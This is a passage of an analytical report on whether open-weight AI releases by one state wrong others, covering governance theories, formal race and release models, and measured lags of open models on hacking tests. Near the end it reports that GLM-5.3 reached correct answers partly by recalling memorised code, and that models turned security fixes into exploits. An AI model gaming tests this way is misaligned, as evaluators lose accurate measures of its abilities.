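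Much also depends on B's own abilities. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats AI sovereignty as a capacity to choose. Few states can control every part of the technology. According to Belli, sovereignty depends on whether a state can still make consequential choices, such as switching providers, imposing conditions, adapting systems and taking part in international rule-making. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government commission's similar view that France's lag in AI limits the country's "collective ability to make choices aligned with our values and interests".

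Belli regards openness as one pillar of this capacity but warns that it can sometimes entrench concentration, because a few dominant firms may build open components into closed products and keep most of the value. A state whose people can't modify or audit an open model risks "passive dependency". Belli's framework has eight layers: data, models, computing capacity, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety frameworks. Releasing a model directly supplies only the second of these. If B runs the downloaded model in a foreign company's data centre, that company can cut B off just as a host could. For the same reason, Belli is sceptical of "sovereign" clouds that rely on foreign providers.

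So the critic's reply is strongest for states that have neither the staff to adapt a model nor the machines to run it, a group that probably includes many of the poorest.

Cooperation could help the weaker states. Belli suggests that they buy computing power jointly and share facilities. Pettit thinks weaker states may need to combine against stronger ones, and wants aid to be multilateral, because a single benefactor could make the recipients dependent on its goodwill. A free AI model from one government could create the same dependence. Ronzoni wants peoples to govern together where they affect one another's freedom, without merging into a single people. As mild encouragement, Ronzoni cites a 2017 survey in which EU citizens, asked to choose a metaphor for the Union, preferred an apartment building to a common home, a courtyard or a sinking ship.

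### A say for those affected

Fung and Gray introduce the claim to a say with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate, while others suffer worse storms. Fung and Gray then suppose that the United States is well governed, expects to benefit and fully supports the project. They ask whether people elsewhere who lose by it should have any influence over it. The case is a lot like an open release, where a private actor does something lawful at home that brings large benefits and risks to people abroad.

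Under the political scientist Robert Dahl's version of the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Robert Goodin, the principle's best-known defender, takes this literally and concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

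Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why electorates used to follow territory. Neighbours' dealings with one another were likely to be frequent, wide-ranging, deep in their effects and almost certain to occur. Such dealings gave people reason to make decisions together, and proximity was only a rough sign of them. Now that people strongly affect others far away, the same reasoning supports giving foreigners a vote. If only some of a state's laws affect foreigners this way, they might vote on those laws alone, much as federal systems assign certain matters to a different level of government.

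Applied to AI, the principle implies that A should not decide alone whether to allow open release. Nor should A alone decide to ban publication, because a ban would hurt people in B who would have used the model to teach or to treat patients. Foreigners should also have a say in any restriction on foreign access. The principle is attractive because it treats these policies alike, but it gives no guidance on how the enlarged electorate should vote.

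The usual objection is that the principle has no boundary. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people whose interests a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. Nobody can know whom a decision will actually affect until after it is made, which is too late to give them a vote on it. If possible effects are enough, almost everyone qualifies, since almost anyone might one day be harmed by a published model or benefit from it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of settling who belongs in which electorate. It adds that if participation rights rest on interests, it is far from obvious that they should be equal. For example, a hospital patient in B may have more at stake than a healthy voter in A.

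Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) argues that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who votes, though there should be some limits on what they vote on. This does not answer an objection from Anna Stilz, which Fung and Gray report. For Stilz, self-determination starts with a group that shares values and priorities. If outsiders who don't share them gain influence over the group's decisions, it may no longer govern itself. A world vote on model releases would protect B from A's choices, but it would do so by subjecting both countries to the choices of everyone else.

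The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a law binds. This seems to exclude people in B when a law in A permits publication, because that law doesn't require them to do anything. But Goodin points out that a state also applies some of its laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism, and that the principle would give these foreigners a vote on at least those laws.

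For AI, this leads to the odd result that people abroad would have a weaker claim to a say after losing a whole service than after receiving it on conditions. Suppose A allows hosted access abroad only to customers who obey its rules on resale and record-keeping. If those rules bind customers in B directly, those customers have a claim to a say. If A instead forbids its companies to serve foreigners at all, the law binds only the companies, and people in B have no claim.

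### Consideration without a veto

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti takes a position between giving foreigners a vote and giving them no say. Benvenisti (2011) proposed that governments must take outsiders into account when a national policy may affect them, even if no treaty requires it. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from other properties by rivers or deserts, and argues that growing interdependence has made this idea outdated. A critic in an online discussion of the theory (Opinio Juris, *AJIL Symposium*, 2013) called the argument ambitious and identified its central premise as the claim that, if all individuals have equal moral worth, a government must justify leaving some of them out of the group for whom it acts.

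The duty is mainly procedural. In the symposium's opening post, Benvenisti argued that letting affected people speak leads to better-informed and more equal results. He also rejected the suspicion that "humanity" would serve as an excuse for intervention, because under his theory a state invites foreigners to speak within its own decision-making. Another contribution, *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013), compares the duty to the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies must prepare.

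Before a model is released, A's regulator might publish an estimate of the effects on other countries, give their governments time to comment, and explain its decision. It could learn that hospitals in B need eight more weeks to install a fix, and that waiting would harm A very little. Even then, A could allow the release at once.

That last freedom makes the duty acceptable to A, but the duty may be worthless to B because A's government can consider an objection and then ignore it. The duty is also hard to apply, because permissive policy often means having no rule, so a company can publish without any official deciding to allow the release. An impact statement has to be attached to an official decision, and A would first have to create one by requiring a licence or at least advance notice. Even Benvenisti's modest duty would therefore restrict open release a little.

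Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, finds support for the theory in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, which used the phrase "trustees of humanity". But the Court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and a duty to people not yet born doesn't automatically extend to foreigners alive today.

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think most of these claims ask too much of states. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, separates humanitarian duties, which people owe to everyone, from socioeconomic justice, which they owe only to fellow members of a state. A state enforces laws on its citizens and makes those laws in their name, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. People in different states do not share such a system, but in Nagel's view they still owe one another relief from extreme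 suffering and protection of basic rights.

Nagel's distinction between humanitarian duties and duties of justice still supports some of B's complaints. An attack that shuts down intensive care units endangers lives, and a humanitarian duty could give A a reason to prevent it. But if B's software industry shrinks because A has looser rules, or B's citizens have to wait a year for a better chatbot, B has no complaint of justice on this view.

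Another sceptical view is that ordinary interdependence wrongs nobody. When Brazil has a good coffee harvest, growers in Vietnam may earn less, yet few people would say that Brazil owes them a vote or compensation. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, argues that democratic theory should ask what a group may permissibly do rather than whom its decisions affect. On this view, if A stays within its rights, B may be disappointed by the result but has not been wronged.

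This seems right about many effects of AI policy, including most that work through prices. But it can't settle the hard cases, because someone still has to say where A's rights end. Publishing a tool that predictably endangers hospitals may fall outside those rights because of the harm. Loss of access is harder to judge. A had no duty to build a model for B, and a company that never served B has taken nothing away. But if a company encouraged B's hospitals to reorganise their work around its model, it seems fair to expect some notice before it withdraws access. That expectation comes from the reliance the company invited, and it would hold even if Nagel is right about distributive justice.

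None of these accounts covers all four channels equally well. B can object most clearly to attacks on grounds of harm, and to problems of access on grounds of domination. When competitive pressure comes from many states at once, background injustice is probably a stronger basis for B's complaint than harm or domination.

| Account | Exposure to harm | Loss of enforcement | Competitive pressure | Loss of access |
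| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Wrong if A's policy adds a serious risk that A could have avoided | Wrong only if damage, cost or risk follows | Usually no complaint | Wrong if B had a claim to continued service |
| Domination | Wrong if attackers gain power to coerce B | No clear complaint if nobody gains power over B | Wrong if a company or state can exploit the threat of leaving | Wrong even before any withdrawal, unless B can switch provider or enforce a treaty |
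| All-affected principle | People in B should have a say | People in B should have a say | People in B should have a say | People in B should have a say |
| All-subjected principle | No say, unless A's law binds people in B | No say, unless A's law binds people in B | No say, unless A's law binds people in B | A say on conditions that bind foreign users, but none on a complete ban |
| Trusteeship | A must consider the risk to B | A must consider the effect on B's rules | A must consider B's losses but may put up with them | A must hear foreign users but may still refuse them |
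| Nagel's limits on justice | A humanitarian complaint if lives or basic rights are at stake | A complaint only if basic rights suffer | No complaint of justice | A complaint only if basic needs depend on access |
| Ordinary interdependence | A complaint only if A exceeds its rights | Usually no complaint | No complaint | No complaint, except perhaps where A's company invited reliance |

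## Formal models of release, delay and competition between states

How much difference a release makes depends on how soon attackers would have found another AI model and whether defenders would have used the extra time. Formal models show which facts like these matter and how much, but they can't establish the facts themselves.

### Whom withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey imagines a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model behind controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

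A laboratory's choice to release or withhold a model affects three groups. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Defenders also look for substitutes, but many cannot get them in these ways. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for substitutes, but more of them appear when a tool is easy to get.

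Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability if the laboratory withholds the model. A group can expect λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)] discounted years of access, where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. This increases with λ, so adversaries get more discounted years than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. With the baseline's ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Defenders therefore lose about two more discounted months of access than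 the best attackers do, even though the restriction is meant to slow attackers down.

Proposition 2 concerns how much release adds by a given date. Release gives everyone the capability at once, but only those who would otherwise still lack it on that date gain anything. If q is how useful the capability is to a group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, the expected gain at time t is q·e^(−λt). After one year, release adds about 0.39 of the capability's full value for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and nearly all of it for opportunists, who had no substitute. Release can add more for adversaries than for defenders if the capability is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the capability, and release adds slightly more for the adversaries.

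Neither result shows whether release is a good idea. For that, Proposition 3 uses a simplified version of the model in which harm is proportional to capability. Suppose adversaries would never find a substitute. Let L be the net loss from release in that case, and let H be the discounted harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. With θ = L/H, release is better than control if adversaries' substitution rate exceeds

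λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries would need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, release is better only if they would need less than about nine months. There is no threshold if opportunistic misuse is bad enough to push θ to 1 or above, because control is then better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. There is also none if L is negative, because release is then always better.

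### How another state's releases enter the model

A group's substitution rate is the sum of the rates for its separate routes, one of which is foreign releases. A foreign government's policy can therefore weaken an option that another state still formally has.

Take the defender-first window. It gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey's Proposition 5 puts the probability of this at

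[μ/(μ + λ)] · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5, a one-year window works about 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose, as an illustration, that a third state starts letting its companies publish comparable models, and that this adds 2 to the adversaries' rate. The same window then works only 46 per cent of the time. A longer window barely helps, because most of the failures happen early.

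### How stable the ranking is

Commey also ranks the four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large capability gap does disproportionate damage. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The window's length means little because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey set.

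Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, over 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3 per cent, close to the 33.4 per cent for safeguarded weights.

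Within the main set, controlled access came out best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent as adversaries' substitution went from slowest to fastest, and from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the everyday benefits of openness grew. So an argument based only on how quickly adversaries catch up leaves out factors that matter at least as much.

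The model also excludes common shocks, such as a single leak that supplies every group on the same day. It leaves out how adversaries and defenders respond to each other's efforts, which is a serious omission for any situation that resembles an arms race.

### Defenders in a second state

Commey's planner adds up all benefits and harms wherever they fall, so the model does not distinguish between states. The following extension to two states, A and B, is only an illustration. A's defenders find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.70 a year, and B's at 0.20. In each state, a unit of capability prevents 3 units of harm when defenders have it, and causes 1 unit when sophisticated adversaries have it and 0.8 when opportunists do. Opportunists can reach both states equally easily.

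B's defenders might be slow because they can't get a model, in which case release solves their problem. Or they might lack the staff and machines to use one, and so need two years to deploy even a free download. The table shows the situation one year after A's company publishes.

| | State A | State B, if it lacks access | State B, if it lacks staff and machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability added to defenders | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0 |
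| Harm prevented | 1.49 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Harm caused | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Net effect | +0.30 | +1.27 | −1.19 |

If A's government considers only A, it allows the release in either case. The release greatly benefits B if B lacked access. But if B lacked staff and machines, it loses about four times as much as A gains, and a planner who counted both states would have waited.

A's restraint can harm B just as much. If a unit of capability in defenders' hands prevents only 2 units of harm, release leaves A about 0.2 worse off, so A withholds the model. The version of B that lacks access would have gained 0.45 from release, and a joint planner would have released the model. A government that ignores effects on foreigners can therefore err either by releasing or by withholding, and knowing that B's defenders are slow is not enough to tell which error it is making.

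### One permissive state among ten

So far only one state has had a model to publish. When several do, the most permissive of them can decide for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study agents who can each take some action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each of N agents has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one acts is

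1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten states each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly permitting a release, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. This can happen even if no state is reckless or selfish. One careful state can do little to reduce the risk, because even if it never makes the mistake, there is still a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will.

This assumes that the governments' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same safety assessment, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the probability that at least one was wrong would be 5 per cent. If five relied on one assessment and five on another, it would be just under 10 per cent. Governments that read the same research and talk to the same companies are probably somewhere between these cases and full independence. But sharing information also makes a single bad assessment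 more dangerous, because more governments rely on it.

The 40 per cent figure also applies only if the release is a mistake. If the release would instead benefit the world, but each government is so cautious that it has only a 50 per cent chance of recognising this, the probability that at least one of the ten permits it is 99.9 per cent. Because one government's permission is enough, dividing authority among several makes beneficial releases more likely as well as harmful ones.

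A treaty that let any state veto a release would create the opposite problem, because one state's mistake could block a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same curse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. If each of ten states wrongly blocks a beneficial release 5 per cent of the time, the group loses it 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote does much better in their simulations, at least when errors are independent. But they see problems in deciding who should vote. If only states able to build the model take part, the vote leaves out those that gave up the capability because they thought it dangerous, which biases the result towards release. They also note that where no international law exists, deferring to national law only moves the curse to the level of states, since the nation that judges the action most favourably is the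 most likely to allow it.

One objection is that a good deal of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise it using Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and concede that their principle might not have improved history. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess unilateralism was a useful correction, in which case the historical record could be good even if the bias is real.

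The assumption that everyone wants the common good seems at least as doubtful for AI policy. A government may judge the effects of a release correctly and still permit it because the benefits are domestic and the harm falls on other countries. Better information would not change such a decision.

### Rivalry and safety

When states compete, even a government that dislikes risk may accept more of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

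When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. If the team wins, which has probability 1/n, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving e reduces these risks to 0 and 60 per cent.

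In the two-team case, both sides choose a safety level of 0.5. If state B insists on full safety while A stays at 0.5, B's chance of winning drops from 50 to 12.5 per cent, but the risk of disaster only falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. Competitive pressure here means that B can still pass a strict safety law, but it would lose most of its chance of winning for a small reduction in risk.

The result depends on there being a single prize and a disaster that only the winner can cause. It also leaves out most states, because they have no team in the race. These states bear the risk but have no safety level to choose. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reaches the related conclusion, without equations, that nationally enforced standards are less viable when there is a race to the bottom and that some international governance is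 needed.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds timing by having rival states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A state that is close behind and very hostile deploys it before it is safe, but the shared risk falls if that state catches up.

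A simple example (not taken from the paper) shows why. Suppose the laggard's loss is 1 if there is a disaster and e if it loses the race. If it waits, it is certain to lose the race. If it gambles, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of losing the race anyway. Its expected loss from gambling is 0.2 + 0.4e, which is less than e whenever e is above one third. If the laggard were so far behind that its chance of winning was only 5 per cent, with the same risk of disaster, gambling would make sense only if e were above 0.8. If it had drawn level, it would have a fair chance of winning with a safer version and so less reason to gamble.

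Openly releasing a model's weights can therefore lift a state that is far behind into the dangerous position just behind the leader, or lift a runner-up out of that position. A single release could have both effects, on different states.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns of risk compensation. Making the riskiest version of a technology safer can tempt states to use it if they are not already doing so. For instance, a state might use a cautious version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because the powerful version carries a 30 per cent risk. If research cuts the 30 per cent to 15, the state may switch, which triples the actual risk. Safety research that A shares with the world could have this effect in B. Where states already use the powerful version, the research reduces the danger.

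*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The agreement can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose by breaking it. When the rewards for leadership are high, however, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. A leader that releases its discoveries unconditionally can no longer offer them in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

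### Openness in the race models of 2025 and 2026

In recent models, openness is mainly a choice made by companies. In *Why Open Source?* (2026), Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel model a winner-takes-all research race in which players choose full or partial openness. They prove that it is computationally hard in general to determine whether a non-trivial stable set of all-or-nothing choices exists. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer chooses how open to make its model and may offer a partly open one that falls short of the threshold for "open source". A government that sets such a threshold should therefore expect companies to adjust to it.

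Open AI models could slow a race by reducing what companies earn from new models. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that a company earns only what customers will pay for the improvement over the best free model. If the company knows that a much better free model will arrive in a few months, it will earn less from training an expensive new model of its own. This reasoning applies to revenue, though, and a government that wants a military lead may respond to a better free model by spending more.

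Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed argument that openness slows a race. In the model, three laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on capability research during a dangerous "takeoff" period. An extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the industry accepts an extra month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which just offsets the cost of getting its profits later. A laboratory in a race requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and delay also lowers its odds of winning the market. In the baseline, takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the laboratories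 race, and 69 months with a 6 per cent chance under the common rule.

Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so none can win the market by moving faster. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so it has to take into account all the danger it adds. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule.

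As Gan says, real releases are far from this ideal. They come late and leave some research private. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. That omission is decisive for relations between states, because if A's laboratories publish everything and B's publish nothing, B's have all of A's findings as well as their own, and the two countries keep competing with A at a disadvantage. Published weights also differ from published findings, since they let others use a model without fully revealing how to build the next one. Gan's risk figures depend on judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are much less secure than the mechanism.

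The models with states as players, or at least with states in mind, are mostly about restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms, and think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the top speed of development. If either firm's capability gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest case this risk is a constant λ₀ per year. If profits grow at rate k when both firms race, two level firms earn more by keeping pace with safety whenever

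λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)k.

With k at 20 per cent a year and g at one half, the break-even risk is 10 per cent a year. But the two states may not end up at a pace that is better for both. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

In this formal model, the leader holds back because a disaster would harm it too. The model assumes that both countries would share any disaster, which excludes cases where one is much more exposed than the other. For example, if an AI system capable of hacking mainly threatened countries with old hospital software, a well-defended A would face a low λ₀ and keep racing, while B would face a high λ₀.

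The two race models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams that know one another's capabilities usually take more risk, because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The difference seems to be because Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Ongoing relations between governments are closer to the second case, which is an argument for openness about capabilities. Such openness doesn't require publishing weights, because inspectors could test a hosted or unreleased model.

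*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) directly addresses restraint between two countries. A country that holds back is exposed to the other's progress, and domestic rules that slow development can even raise global risk, perhaps by letting a less careful foreign programme take the lead. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses let an agreement last longer. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. There is still no model in which governments choose how open their companies may be and other governments respond by changing their own rules. Without one, it is hard to say whether permissive policies spread from state to state or make other states more cautious.

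### The value of waiting

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so it gives up the chance to decide later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who can learn more by waiting should demand a higher return before doing something irreversible, such as flooding a valley for a dam, even if they don't mind risk.

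Suppose publishing a model would be worth +10 a year to A if the model is safe, which has a probability of 70 per cent, and −15 a year if it is dangerous. The expected value is 2.5 a year, so over two years publishing now is worth 5 and never publishing is worth 0. If a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, A does better to wait and publish only a safe model, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting gives up an expected 2.5 in the first year but avoids an expected loss of 4.5 in the second.

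If A could recall the weights, it should publish at once. It would get 2.5 in the first year and 7 in the second, or 9.5 in total. A hosted model is closer to this case because the provider can withdraw it, but it offers fewer of the benefits.

The argument fails if A learns nothing by waiting, in which case waiting a year and then publishing is worth only 2.5. A could easily learn nothing if the important flaws become apparent only when thousands of outsiders have the weights.

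It can also fail because of what other states do. Suppose there is a probability h that a company in state C publishes an equivalent model during A's year of testing. If it does, A's second year is worth 2.5 whatever the tests show, because the capability is public whether or not A publishes. Waiting is now worth 7 − 4.5h, which is less than 5 once h exceeds about 44 per cent. A careful government would then publish a model it would have preferred to test. This can happen even if C's company never publishes, because A's decision depends on how likely it thinks publication is. If C reasons about A in the same way, both may publish early even though both would have preferred to wait.

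Waiting can also do irreversible damage. A later release can't undo the harm to patients whom the model would have helped during the year of testing, or to defenders hit in the meantime by attackers using a substitute. In the example, if withholding the model for the first year did more than 2 units of lasting harm, A should publish immediately even with no rival.

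## Measurements of how released models spread and what harm follows

A government that wants to delay public access to a dangerous capability needs to know how long the delay can last. Researchers can estimate this by measuring the time between a hosted model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Measuring how many people use open-weight models is harder, and measuring the damage those models do is harder still.

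### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. A data analyst could do some of the tasks, while others required ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier.

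AISI also ran the models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and nobody was defending the network. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months comes from these two results. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

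Other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that put open-weight models 5.7 months behind. The study rated models by the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the scores of the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier on an index by Epoch AI.

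The lag in general ability tends to be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available hosted model first scored at least as well as each open-weight model to when that model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. On a different general index, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

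| What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A full attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking tasks rated by human working time | Open-weight models generally | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, on an index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Leading open-weight models | 4 months |
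| General ability, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, at release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from when the counting starts. Raschka also gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 93 days, because by 3 December its weights had been public for 29 days and no open-weight model had overtaken it. Counted this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

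The starting date also matters for GLM-5.3. Counting back six or seven months from its release in August gives January or February 2026. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published its figure, gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a hosted model whose hacking ability helped prompt international warnings. So the same figure could mean that GLM-5.3 falls short of Mythos Preview or that it roughly matches it.

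The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and this may inflate the scores of open-weight models in particular.

Any model can score higher on a test when it remembers the test material. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it would probably help less with a flaw that was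 in the original. Irregular had also seen hosted models use remembered code, so this finding casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the lag between open-weight and hosted models.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use. In the Lyptus study, one hosted model could handle tasks of about three hours, but this rose to more than ten hours when it could process five times as much text. Attackers who use more computing than the testers did could do better than the published scores suggest. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

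All these comparisons use hosted models that a company has released or announced. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory warned governments when it reached those scores, the governments would have more time than the published lag implies.

### What a few months are worth to a state

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the most capable hosted systems. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, as having similarly strong abilities. If so, defenders had about four months to prepare. In Commey's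 baseline, sophisticated adversaries take much longer, about a year, to find a substitute.

Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile. GLM-5.3 appeared less capable in Irregular's tests. It completed three of thirteen attack scenarios at least once, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

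Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the period between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. In controlled experiments, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to attack six recent releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The experiments don't show that criminals have done this, but they suggest that published fixes could help attackers wherever users receive updates late.

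The same number of months therefore helps some states more than others. A state that installs updates within days can use the time well. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, a British official advises organisations to take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them. If B's hospitals depend on such systems, having seven months instead of four helps little unless they can replace the equipment in that time. A state also loses much of the benefit if its defenders cannot access the leading hosted models, which others are using to find flaws.

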